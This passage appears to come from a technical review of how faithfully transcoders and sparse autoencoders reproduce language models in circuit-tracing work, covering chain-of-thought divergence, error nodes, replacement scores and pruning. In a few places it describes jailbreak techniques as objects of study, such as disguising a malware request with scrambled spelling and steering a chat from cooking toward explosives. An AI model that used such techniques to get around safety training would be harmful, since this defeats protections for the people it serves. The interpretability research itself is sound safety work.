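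*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes a public set of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The set includes transcoders for every layer of every model and CLTs for the two smallest models. Google trained two versions of each dictionary. The first was trained on text like Gemma 3's pre-training data. To make the second, the team continued training the first on chats that combined user messages from two public collections, one of them LMSYS-Chat-1M, with replies generated by the matching chat model.

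Researchers can use one version for web text and the other for conversations, which avoids the trade-off in the Qwen study. Starting the chat version from the web-text version should keep many features comparable between the two. The chat replies come from the model under study, whereas those in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many chatbots.

The paper's main text gives no fidelity scores on conversations. Unless it states otherwise, its evaluations use text from the pre-training distribution, and its fidelity scores leave out the special tokens for padding and for the start and end of a sequence. Yet Google DeepMind (2025), announcing the release in December, presented the chat versions as tools for analysing jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), refusals and whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. A researcher who uses them for these purposes would first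 have to measure their fidelity on such text.

### Long replies and chains of thought

Writing a whole reply is a much harder test than top-1 agreement, which compares two models one token at a time on the same preceding text. When a model writes a reply, it continues from its own earlier tokens, so a single disagreement changes the input for every later token.

Suppose that a replacement model agrees with the original on 99% of tokens and that each token is independent of the others. With both models always choosing the most likely token, the probability that they write the same 200 tokens is

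$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

On average, the first disagreement comes at token 100. To match every token in half of all 200-token replies, the replacement would need about 99.65% agreement per token. For a 2,000-token *chain of thought*, the working that a reasoning model writes out before its answer, it would need about 99.97%. Chains of thought can be much longer than 2,000 tokens.

Independence is a pessimistic assumption if some prompts are harder than others. Suppose that agreement is 99.9% on nine prompts in ten and 90.9% on the tenth, so that the average is still 99%. The replacement then matches the whole reply on

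$$0.9 \times 0.999^{200} + 0.1 \times 0.909^{200} \approx 0.74$$

or 74% of prompts, not 13%, so a team has to measure agreement on whole replies directly.

KL divergence avoids the assumption. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that the original and the replacement give to a whole reply of $n$ tokens, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[ D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, q_i) \big]$$

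where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two next-token distributions at position $i$, and the average runs over text written by the original. The divergences at each token simply add up. At an average of 0.02 per token, which sounds small, a 200-token reply has a divergence of 4. The replacement then typically gives the original's reply about 2% ($e^{-4}$) of the probability that the original gives it.

On the Mistral replies, the SAE trained on the chat model raised the loss by 0.30 per token, which adds up to 60 over 200 tokens and makes the reply about $10^{26}$ times less probable. That SAE replaced the vector at only one layer. A replacement model changes every layer, but only the MLP outputs, which may be less sensitive. In Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream consistently raised the loss more than SAEs on MLP and attention outputs.

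The most useful figure for transcoders on reasoning models comes from the adapters for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B described earlier, which still disagreed with the reasoning model at 9.2% of positions. If tokens were independent, the chance of matching at every position would be 38% over ten tokens and less than 1% over fifty. Zhuo and colleagues tested partly on reasoning traces, but their main score combines these with the other test data.

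An exact match is stricter than most researchers need, since two chains of thought can word the same steps differently. But a looser test, such as whether both models reach the same final answer, would pass a replacement that got there by different steps. A more informative test is to feed the replacement the original's chain of thought and record where the two models' predictions differ. A difference between "so" and "therefore" would matter little, but one at a number, or at the word where the model starts to correct itself, would put most circuits for that passage in doubt.

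### Disguised and misspelled text

Ameisen and colleagues give an example where the transcoder largely fails on obfuscated text. A user disguises a request for harmful software with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refuses. In the attribution graph, features related to refusal are active on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, but almost all the nodes on the disguised tokens are error nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the researchers could not trace what in the request set off the refusal.

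The model handled the obfuscated request at least well enough to refuse it, so its MLPs must have passed on some information about the request that the transcoder failed to capture. This can happen because the model has trained on far more text than the transcoder, probably including plenty of odd spelling.

The researchers say the errors may not be surprising, because the prompt is far from typical text. They do not say which part of the model's computation the CLT missed. It may have missed the step that reassembles words. Scrambled spelling splits a word into unusual fragments, which early layers must combine to identify the intended word. A transcoder may have features for the ordinary word but none for that combination of fragments. A researcher could test this by writing a harmless request plainly and then disguising it one word at a time. If the error jumps on each disguised word and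 stays low on the others, spelling is the likely cause.

This prompt shows that such failures can occur on the kind of text that safety researchers want to explain. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate a limitation, so it isn't evidence of how often they happen.

Less extreme changes to the input can also affect the features. *At the Edge of Understanding* (ICML 2026) used SAEs to study language models on unusual inputs, including subtle typos and jailbreak prompts. On these inputs, the models worked with more spurious concepts, as measured by the SAEs. The researchers used this increase to measure how far a prompt is from normal text and to guide light fine-tuning. They report that the fine-tuning made models much more resistant to attacks while preserving their general reasoning. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

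The researchers attribute the extra concepts to a fault in the model, which they think gets confused by unfamiliar input. But an SAE given unfamiliar vectors could also activate the wrong features even if the model processes the input well. The success of the further training supports the researchers' explanation, since correcting a fault that existed only in the SAE should not make the model more robust. Both faults could still occur together. In the Mistral and Qwen tests, SAEs also used more features on unfamiliar text, which in those tests was ordinary conversation or web pages.

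Under either reading, the number of active features can serve as a warning sign without running the original MLP for comparison. This works only for dictionaries where the number can vary, which rules out TopK. A normal count also doesn't prove fidelity. If the features for a disguised word do not exist, few may fire, and the missing part goes into the error. An unusually high or low count is a reason to look at the error itself.

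### Code and other specialised text

The evidence on code is thin. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project for an AI safety course, applied SAEs trained on two base models to finetuned versions of those models, Gemma-2b for coding and Mistral-7B for mathematics. Performance dropped significantly on almost all measures for the coding model but stayed within a reasonable range for the mathematics model.

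These results don't show that code is harder than mathematics, because the coding model came from the Gemma family and the mathematics model from the Mistral family. Transfer to chat also failed badly on Gemma v1 2B. The difference may have more to do with how far each model's weights had moved. Friedman and colleagues provide better evidence that a change of language matters, though they studied simplified attention heads rather than transcoders. Those heads agreed with the original less often on unfamiliar programming languages than on Java.

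A feature's meaning may also change from one domain to the next. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested this on *answerability*, a model's ability to recognise whether a question can be answered, using SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and a range of datasets. Within a dataset, simple classifiers trained directly on the residual stream did better than SAE features. Across datasets, SAE features performed inconsistently. An SAE could have this problem even if it reconstructed every dataset equally well. In circuit tracing, a label that a researcher gave a feature after reading web text may therefore not fit what the feature does in a conversation.

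For code, or for a language other than English, a team can repeat the design of the Qwen study with one transcoder trained on general text, one trained on the domain, and test sets from both. Testing each transcoder on both sets gives four scores, which show how much fidelity the general transcoder loses in the domain and how much the specialised one loses on general text. If training a second transcoder is too expensive, the general one's scores on the two test sets still show whether there is a gap, though part of it may arise because the domain is harder for any transcoder to reconstruct.

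### Rankings that change with the text

Transcoders may all do worse on an unfamiliar domain, and their ranking may also change, so the best one on web text may not be the best one there. A study of a cruder kind of substitute gives a reason to suspect that the ranking changes.

Yu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation*, replaced two consecutive blocks of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, including both attention and MLP, with a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector). They fitted the map in several ways, and their main comparison was between a map trained to reproduce the original blocks' output and one trained to minimise the model's next-token loss. Both were trained with the same optimiser for 256 steps on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2. They repeated this at three places in the model with three training orders, which makes nine pairs.

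On held-out WikiText-2 articles, the version trained on next-token loss had the lower loss in all nine pairs, by 0.19 on average. On LAMBADA, which draws on novels, the version trained to reproduce the vector had the lower loss in all nine, by 0.16, 0.20 and 0.07 at the three places. A similar test on GPT2-small, with a reconstruction fitted by least squares, gave the same reversal at all five places tested.

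The ranking that reversed here was by *task loss*, which measures how well each model predicted the text, not how faithful it was to the original. On WikiText-2, the version trained on next-token loss predicted the text better but was less faithful, with a higher reconstruction error and a higher KL divergence from the original. The study therefore does not settle whether a ranking by fidelity would hold when the text changes. It does show that a substitute can improve its score on familiar text by learning something about that text instead of copying the original more closely, and that this gain can disappear or turn into a loss on other text.

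Some rankings stayed the same. For Qwen3, the maps fitted by least squares had a lower loss than those trained step by step to reproduce the vector, at all three places and on both kinds of text. But both versions trained on next-token loss, using Wikipedia text, did worse on the fiction in LAMBADA than a model with the two blocks deleted.

The effect is probably weaker for transcoders. The maps were trained on only 21 articles, while transcoders are trained on hundreds of millions of tokens or more, and a map for two whole blocks has to approximate much more than a transcoder for one MLP does. Transcoders are also usually trained for reconstruction, which held up better in this study. When teams add a loss term for the model's predictions, as McDougall and colleagues did for a few of their dictionaries, they usually use the KL divergence from the original model's output, which rewards matching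 the original model and not just predicting the text.

Still, the result affects how a researcher should choose between two transcoders for a study of chat circuits. A KL divergence of 0.10 on web text, compared with 0.12, is a weak reason to prefer one over the other. Scoring both transcoders on a few hundred conversations, in the model's own template and with the template tokens included, would be a better basis.

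## Why a circuit for one prompt needs its own fidelity check

A few hundred conversations can show which of two transcoders is better for studying chat, but a researcher then draws an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph comes from the local replacement model, whose output on that prompt exactly equals the original model's. This match can't serve as the fidelity check for the prompt, because it holds for every transcoder, including one that has learned nothing.

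### Why the local replacement model always matches

Researchers build the local replacement model in three steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record the residual stream, the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the output $y^{l}_{t}$ of the MLP at every layer $l$ and token $t$.
2. Feed the recorded residual stream to the transcoders, which give a reconstruction $\hat{y}^{l}_{t}$ at each layer and token. Store the error $e^{l}_{t} = y^{l}_{t} - \hat{y}^{l}_{t}$.
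3. Build a model in which attention and normalisation keep their recorded values, and in which each MLP's output is the transcoder's output plus the stored error, now a constant.

The match follows one layer at a time. Both models start from the same token vectors. If the residual stream entering a layer is the same in both, attention adds the same vector in both. The transcoder then reads the same input as in step 2 and gives the same reconstruction, and adding the stored error turns it into the true output:

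$$\hat{y}^{l}_{t} + e^{l}_{t} = \hat{y}^{l}_{t} + \left(y^{l}_{t} - \hat{y}^{l}_{t}\right) = y^{l}_{t}$$

The next layer therefore also gets the right input, and so on up to the logits. Identical inputs produce identical attention patterns, so the match doesn't require freezing attention. Researchers freeze it to make one feature's effect on another linear.

Nothing in this argument requires $\hat{y}$ to be close to $y$. Take an MLP whose true output at some token is $(4, 3)$, and three transcoders of very different quality:

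| Transcoder | Its output | Stored error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | (4, 2.9) | (0, 0.1) | (4, 3) |
| Dead (no feature ever fires) | (0, 0) | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Badly wrong | (−10, 7) | (14, −4) | (4, 3) |

If every layer had a dead transcoder, one whose features never activate, the attribution graph would contain only input tokens, error nodes and output logits. The local replacement model would still predict the same token with the same probability as the original model.

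Ameisen and colleagues point out that the exact match does not guarantee that the local replacement model uses the same mechanisms as the original model. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that agrees with a curve at one point and diverges from it further away. This comparison slightly overstates how well the local replacement model matches the original, because a first-order Taylor approximation also has the right slope at its point, whereas a constant error corrects only the value. Olah's datapoint feature gave exactly the right output on its one input, but its Jacobian was quite unlike the real layer's.

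### The argument for checking each prompt

The case for a separate check has three premises:

1. A circuit drawn from an attribution graph is a claim about one prompt.
2. An average score gives, at most, the probability that the replacement model does well on a prompt drawn in the same way as the test set.
3. Researchers do not draw the prompts they study in that way.

If all three hold, the average does not establish fidelity on the studied prompt, and somebody has to measure it there.

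Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph for this prompt, one route to the answer goes through features for Texas, and a shorter one bypasses them. How well the replacement model handles patents has little to do with whether Haiku uses those Texas features to answer this prompt.

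You can't tell from an average fidelity score whether the replacement works on a particular prompt, even one that resembles the test set. The CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer model matched the original's top token on 50% of test prompts, so a new prompt of that kind is about as likely to match as not. With a score of 98%, a team that traced 200 prompts would still expect about four failures and would not know from the score which prompts they were.

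Researchers tend to pick prompts that show rare or puzzling behaviour, such as a jailbreak, a rhyme or a hallucination. Fidelity on the prompts they pick is not necessarily below average, since many are short factual sentences, which may be easier for the transcoders than a typical web page. A circuit needs its own check because the average doesn't show whether fidelity on its prompt is higher or lower.

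Checking fidelity on each prompt takes little computation compared with building the circuit. The check needs one run of the original model and one of the replacement, while computing the attribution graph requires a backward pass for each of many features. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, each graph for an 8-billion-parameter model took about four minutes.

### How far a result carries to similar prompts

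Researchers could instead test fidelity on prompts that closely resemble the one they want to explain. This is a better guide than a web-text average, but it assumes that similar prompts use similar circuits. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using indirect object identification, a task that many circuit studies have used. The model reads text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

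They wrote 15 versions of the surrounding wording and combined each with two orders of the names, with the person who receives the drink coming either first or second. With 100 examples of each combination, this made 3,000 prompts. For every prompt that a model answered correctly, they traced a separate circuit with a method they call ACC++. It finds the small set of signals that cause an attention head to attend to a particular token, then traces each signal back to the component that wrote it. They tested GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

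Circuits were compared by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of the two circuits' distinct components that appear in both. Two circuits of ten components that share six have a distance of $1 - 6/14 \approx 0.57$.

None of the models had a single circuit for the task. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups by name order. In Pythia-160M, which is similar in size and design, they grouped by wording, and name order made little consistent difference. Gemma-2 2B had no sharp groups of either kind. Its circuits for prompts with the same template differed from one another about as much as circuits from the whole dataset did.

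ACC++ does not use a replacement model, so transcoder errors can't have produced these differences. But the evidence is indirect, because ACC++ explains attention decisions and a transcoder replaces MLPs. The result also depends on how finely one compares circuits. The groups were most distinct when Franco and colleagues counted the direction that carries each signal, and less distinct when they counted only the heads and MLPs involved. Two prompts may therefore share most of their heads and MLPs and still count as having different circuits.

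They propose to describe each group by a representative circuit, the one with the smallest average distance to the others in the group. A fidelity check could likewise use one test set for each group. But the groups differed even between two small models of similar design, and a researcher who has not yet traced any circuits does not know what they are. Checking fidelity on the prompt itself does not require knowing the groups.

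### Mechanisms found despite the errors

Ameisen and colleagues respond to worries about reconstruction error by pointing out that they found interesting mechanisms in their case studies even though the graphs contained error nodes. This is a fair response when the claim is that a mechanism is present. If a graph shows a path through Texas features, and changing those features in the original model changes its answer as the graph predicts, the path is real whatever else the transcoder missed.

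The published cases are a limited guide to a new prompt because they are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They stress that the figure is hard to pin down, and it rests on their own judgement of what is satisfying. They call their case studies existence proofs and a biased sample, and even in these cases the mechanisms they describe are a small part of what the model does. A researcher with a new graph does not know in advance whether it will give satisfying insight.

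Errors also matter much more for claims that a mechanism is absent. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it often activates features for candidate rhyme words at the end of the first line, before it starts the second. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the model may not always plan, or that the CLT may have no features for some of the planned words. Checking the reconstruction error at the line break in each poem would help to distinguish these explanations, because the CLT is less likely to have missed a plan where the error is low.

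Low reconstruction error does not guarantee a useful graph either. Ameisen and colleagues describe several kinds of prompt on which their graphs fail, and most have nothing to do with how well the transcoder copies the MLPs:

| Prompt | What the graph contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A story that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt" | Direct links from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" | Why the model attended to "Sally", which is that it followed an earlier "Aunt" |
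| A multiple-choice question on the year the Second World War ended | A feature for tokens that follow "(b)" | How the model recognised 1945 as the right answer |
| A question about a person the model may or may not know | Features that are active | "Can't answer" features that other features have suppressed |
| The disguised malware request | Almost only error nodes on the disguised words | What the MLPs computed from those words |

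Only the malware request is a failure of reconstruction. In the "Aunt Sally" and multiple-choice cases, the crucial step is where the model attends, which the graph treats as fixed, so a perfect transcoder would leave the same gap. The suppressed features are missing because a graph by default includes only active ones. To find them, the researchers paired prompts about a known person (Michael Jordan) with prompts about an invented one (Michael Batkin) and focused on features active on at least one prompt of each pair. So the one-quarter figure is not an estimate of how often the transcoder is faithful, and a good fidelity score on a prompt does not mean that its graph will explain much.

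### Running the check

To test fidelity on a prompt, a researcher first runs the uncorrected replacement model, which has no stored errors and computes its own attention patterns. The researcher then compares its output with the original model's at the position whose prediction the circuit is meant to explain. Useful measures are whether the top tokens match, the KL divergence, and the probability that the replacement gives to the original's top token. When the top tokens differ, this probability shows whether the replacement ranked the original's token a close second or gave it almost no weight.

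Running attention normally also tests how transcoder errors affect where the model attends, which the graph leaves out. In the multiple-choice example, three features that seem to mark the correct option affect the answer, probably by drawing attention to that option. If the transcoder reproduced them badly, the uncorrected model could attend to the wrong option and give the wrong letter. The local replacement model would not show this error because its attention is frozen.

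Passing the test means that the transcoder features and the model's own attention are enough to produce the prediction, though possibly through a different computation than the original model's. Failing means that the prediction depends on information in the stored errors that the features don't capture, and the next step is to find where those errors occur. The graph may still be useful, since one bad reconstruction can cause the failure.

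For that, the researcher returns to the original model's activations and calculates the normalised reconstruction error separately for each layer and token. These are the same errors that appear as error nodes in the graph. Here is an invented map for four tokens of the Dallas prompt:

| Layer | "capital" | "state" | "Dallas" | "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 7% | 12% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 71% | 12% |
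| 15 | 11% | 8% | 64% | 14% |
| 20 | 38% | 41% | 44% | 40% |

The average error across the 16 cells is about 25%, not far from the 21.7% of the largest Haiku CLT, but the errors have two sources. Layer 20 is mediocre on every token, which suggests that its transcoder is weak. At layers 10 and 15, the transcoder does well except on "Dallas", where it misses about two-thirds of the MLP's output. If the circuit shows the model working out "Texas" at that token and those layers, its features account for only about a third of the MLP's output at the most important step.

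The error ratio in such a map becomes unstable where the MLP's output is close to the layer's average, so a researcher should also look at the length of the error vector. A value of 40% also means little without a comparison. On a few hundred ordinary texts, the same transcoder might have a median error of 40% at that layer, or its error might exceed 40% on only one token in a hundred.

The map does not show which errors affect the prediction. One way to test this is to rerun the replacement model with the stored errors added back for one token or one layer at a time. If restoring the errors on "Dallas" makes the replacement model predict "Austin" again, the transcoder's failure on that token probably changed the prediction. The test is approximate because the stored errors come from the original model's activations, and the replacement model's activations differ from those.

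### Fidelity in two studies from 2026

Two recent studies that draw circuits with transcoders each report about 99% agreement with the original model. Neither figure shows that the features were faithful on the prompts whose circuits the researchers interpret.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* divides an agent's memory into three stages. The model extracts facts from a conversation, decides whether to add or change a stored fact, and later answers questions from the store. The researchers tested 50 prompts per stage for each of four model sizes, and averaged over the stages:

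| Model size (parameters) | Top-1 agreement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| 4 billion | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| 8 billion | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| 14 billion | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

The paper defines agreement as a share of prompts, but its summary says that the replacement for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, matched on 98.7% "of tokens". The arithmetic supports the definition. Three stages of 50 prompts give 150 predictions, one per prompt, and 148 out of 150 is 98.7%, while 146 out of 150 is 97.3%. The smallest model's figure therefore means two mismatches in 150 predictions. If both came from the same stage, agreement there would be 96%.

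The researchers build their circuits from a local replacement model with the errors added back. They also don't specify whether the fidelity test used that model or the uncorrected one. If it used the corrected model, agreement should be perfect apart from rounding, and the 98.7% figure would not measure the transcoders' fidelity. The very low KL values make this a real possibility. However, the prompts stop partway through a structured answer, and in the second stage the model only has to choose among four commands, so even an uncorrected replacement might do well.

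The researchers traced circuits only on prompts that the model had handled correctly, then used the resulting features to diagnose 193 wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model. They identified the right stage in 76.2% of cases, so the features carry some information about failures. But the researchers report no separate fidelity figure for the prompts the model got wrong.

The second study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026), compared graphs for 30 harmless prompts with graphs for 30 matching jailbreak attempts on Llama-2-7B-chat, an open chat model from Meta. It reports a KL divergence of 0.0027 and top-1 agreement of 99.2%, in the same range as the agent-memory study. It is clearer than that study about what these figures mean, because it credits both to the error correction.

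Wagle and colleagues also ran the replacement without the errors on ten samples, and the KL divergence rose from 0.0014 to 46.96. A model that gave every one of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$, so the uncorrected replacement was much worse than random guessing. The increase is mainly evidence that the transcoders alone did not reproduce the model on those samples. Wagle and colleagues take it as proof that a faithful graph needs error nodes, but it is weaker evidence for that.

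The layer-by-layer figures point the same way. In the text, the researchers state that every layer has a normalised error below 2%. In their table, this is true of only 4 of the 32 layers. Their main analysis uses the first six:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised error | 2.5% | 0.0% | 17.5% | 78.8% | 10.5% | 56.0% |
| Active features per token | 2.5 | 179.4 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 3.5 |

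Layers 3 and 5 have the highest errors in the model. These values are averages over a held-out validation set. The researchers report no separate figure for the jailbreak prompts, which are probably harder for the transcoders than ordinary text.

The study's main result depended on how many layers the graphs covered. For each pair of prompts, the researchers measured *path rerouting*, which is how much the weights of the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph changed under attack. Across the 30 pairs, its correlation with attack success was 0.461, though only four attacks succeeded. When they extended the graphs to the first 16 layers, the correlation fell to 0.213 and was no longer statistically significant. The rerouting values from the two analyses were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.059.

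Wagle and colleagues attribute the drop to poor transcoders at layers 3 and 5 to 10, and argue that the original result stands because the first six layers are "consistently high-fidelity". But layers 3 and 5 are among those six, so if poor reconstruction can distort the paths in the longer analysis, it can also distort them in the shorter one.

Comparing pairs of prompts adds the risk that a difference in transcoder error will look like rerouting. Suppose the transcoders miss 10% of the MLP output on "Tell me about cooking techniques" and 50% on the attack that steers the conversation from cooking to explosives. Many features would then differ between the two graphs even if the model had processed both prompts in much the same way. Running the uncorrected model on all 60 prompts and mapping the error on each would show whether the two groups differ in this way. If they do, the researchers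 could check whether rerouting still predicts success among pairs with similar errors, although four successful attacks are too few for a firm answer.

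## Replacement and completeness scores for a single prompt

Ameisen and colleagues use the edges of the attribution graph to estimate how much reconstruction errors matter to the prediction. A map of the errors does not show this. They compute two scores. The *replacement score* is the share of paths to the output, weighted by strength, that start at input tokens rather than at error nodes. The *completeness score* is the share of the input to the graph's influential nodes that does not come from error nodes.

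### From edge weights to influence

Both scores start from the graph's edge weights, which can be negative. The calculation has four steps:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide each weight by the total weight entering the same target, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
3. Add up the strengths of all the paths between each pair of nodes. A path's strength is the product of its edges in $A$.
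4. Average the rows for the output logits, weighting each by the probability that the model gives to that token.

The third step produces the *indirect influence matrix*:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

$A$ covers paths of one edge, $A^2$ covers paths of two edges, and so on. The sum is finite because edges only run forward through the model, so no path can loop. If $p_k$ is the probability of output token $k$, the influence of a node $s$ is

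$$\text{influence}(s) = \sum_k p_k\, B_{k,s}$$

The pseudocode in Ameisen et al. multiplies $B$ by the probabilities on the wrong side, which would give every node an influence of zero, so a reimplementation should follow the formula instead.

The fourth step matters when the model is unsure of the next token. By default, the open-source library described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those make up 95% of the probability. Suppose a model gives "tea" a probability of 0.5 and "coffee" 0.4, and the replacement scores for the two tokens are 0.6 and 0.3. The combined score is the average weighted by probability, $(0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3) / 0.9 \approx 0.47$. A researcher who wants to explain only "tea" should use 0.6. The library also accepts other targets, such as the difference between two logits, and each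 target has its own scores.

### The scores on a small graph

Suppose a graph has one output logit, one feature F, one input token and two error nodes. After normalisation, F supplies 0.8 of the logit's input and one error node supplies the other 0.2. The token and the other error node each supply 0.5 of F's input. The logit has a weight of 1.

| Node | Influence on the logit | Share of its input that is not error |
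|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 0.8 |
| Feature F | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Token | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | (no inputs) |
| Error node feeding F | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | (no inputs) |
| Error node feeding the logit | 0.2 | (no inputs) |

The replacement score compares the influence of the token with that of the token and both error nodes:

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2} = 0.4$$

The completeness score averages the last column, weighted by influence, over the two nodes that have inputs:

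$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.8} = \frac{1.2}{1.8} \approx 0.67$$

Both scores also describe a random walk backwards through the graph from the logit. At each node, the walker picks an incoming edge with probability equal to its normalised weight, and it stops when it reaches a token or an error node. The replacement score is the probability that it stops at a token. The completeness score is the share of steps that do not land on an error node. In the small graph, the walker takes an average of 1.8 steps, of which 0.6, or a third, land on an error node, so the completeness score is two thirds.

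The completeness score depends on whether the average includes tokens and error nodes, which have no inputs. A program that calculates each node's non-error share as 1 minus the share that comes from error nodes gives these nodes a perfect 1. Including them raises the small graph's completeness from 0.67 to $2.2 / 2.8 \approx 0.79$. Zhuo and colleagues describe the score as an average over the fraction of each node's incoming influence that is not error. That fraction has no meaning for a node without inputs, which suggests that the average excludes such nodes and the score is 0.67. The documentation for circuit-tracer does not specify which version the library uses, so a researcher who wants to compare its scores with others should check the code that computes them.

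### Longer paths lower the replacement score

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". They compare graphs from a CLT and a set of PLTs, each with 10 million features:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but the PLT graph's replacement score is much lower. The backward walk explains how this can happen. Every walk ends at either a token or an error node, so on average $1 - \text{replacement}$ steps per walk land on an error. If $W$ is the average number of steps, then

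$$1 - \text{completeness} = \frac{1 - \text{replacement}}{W}$$

For the CLT, $W = 0.39 / 0.20 \approx 2.0$, and for the PLTs, $W = 0.63 / 0.22 \approx 2.9$. The two graphs have about the same proportion of error at each step, but the PLT graph's paths are longer, so they are more likely to pass through an error node. Ameisen and colleagues directly measured the average path length on another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, as 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs.

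The formula also suggests which version of completeness they used. If they had counted nodes without inputs, the CLT figures would imply that walks averaged about one step, so almost no influence passed through features, which is implausible.

A PLT can therefore have a low replacement score even if it reconstructs the MLPs well. A CLT can have a high score without following the same steps as the original model, because its shorter paths can skip some of them, as in the XOR network. Such a shortcut would raise the replacement score if it removed some errors along the way.

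Completeness scores from different teams can differ for the same reason. The Cross-Layer TopK transcoder of Zhuo and colleagues averaged 0.617 on replacement and 0.902 on completeness, compared with 0.61 and 0.80 above. The formula gives an average path of roughly 3.9 steps, or 2.9 if their code counts nodes without inputs. The higher completeness could come from longer paths, from the way their code averages over nodes, or from both, so it does not show that their transcoder is better.

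### What pruning does to the scores

The full attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, too many to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it in two stages. They first keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by its normalised weight times the influence of its target, and keep the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total score. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose both thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary.

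For scoring a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. Here are the results for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, at four node thresholds:

| Share of influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

Every row uses the same model, prompt and transcoder, so completeness falls from 0.87 to 0.58 only because more of the graph has been pruned. An unpruned score therefore reflects what the transcoder missed, while a pruned score also reflects what the researcher chose to leave out. If one paper reports 0.70 for a pruned graph and another reports 0.80 for a full one, the first paper's transcoder may well be better.

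Suppose we split F in the small graph into two features, G and H, which supply 0.7 and 0.1 of the logit's input and each take half of their own input from the token. The replacement and completeness scores are still 0.40 and 0.67. If we then prune H, its 0.1 becomes error, so replacement falls to 0.35 and completeness to 0.62, although the transcoder has not changed.

A node's non-error share after pruning also depends on whether pruned nodes are merged into error nodes before or after taking absolute values. In their joint report *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues merge first, adding each removed node's contribution to the error node at the same layer and token. Suppose a feature receives +5 from a feature that stays in the graph, +3 from one that is pruned, and −2 from the error node at the pruned feature's layer and token. In the full graph, features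 supply 8 of the 10 units of absolute weight, or 80%. Merging first turns the +3 and −2 into an error of +1, so pruning raises the non-error share to $5/6$, or 83%. Merging after taking absolute values lowers it to $5/10$, or 50%.

Software limits can have a similar effect to pruning. The command-line version of circuit-tracer computes edges for at most 7,500 feature nodes by default, according to its PyPI page. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same limit, on the grounds that the remaining nodes are unlikely to be important and that larger graphs do not fit easily in memory. A CLT with 100 active features per token reaches the limit at 75 tokens. A set of PLTs with 47 active features in each of 30 layers has about 1,400 per token and reaches it at the sixth token. Ameisen and colleagues also build some graphs outwards from the most influential nodes, and while doing so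 they count features they have not yet explored as errors. On a long prompt, a researcher should raise the limit and check whether the scores change before attributing low scores to the transcoder.

Pruning is also a reason not to train a transcoder to be as sparse as the final graph. In tests by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, the best graphs of a given final size came from using transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as they wanted in the final graph, then pruning moderately.

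Neither score applies to the simplified diagrams in papers, for which researchers pick a few nodes from the pruned graph and group them by meaning. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave these diagrams unscored because they often omit dull but necessary parts, such as features that indicate a maths problem. A replacement score of 0.61 for a graph doesn't measure how much of the prediction an eight-box diagram accounts for.

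### What a high score can hide

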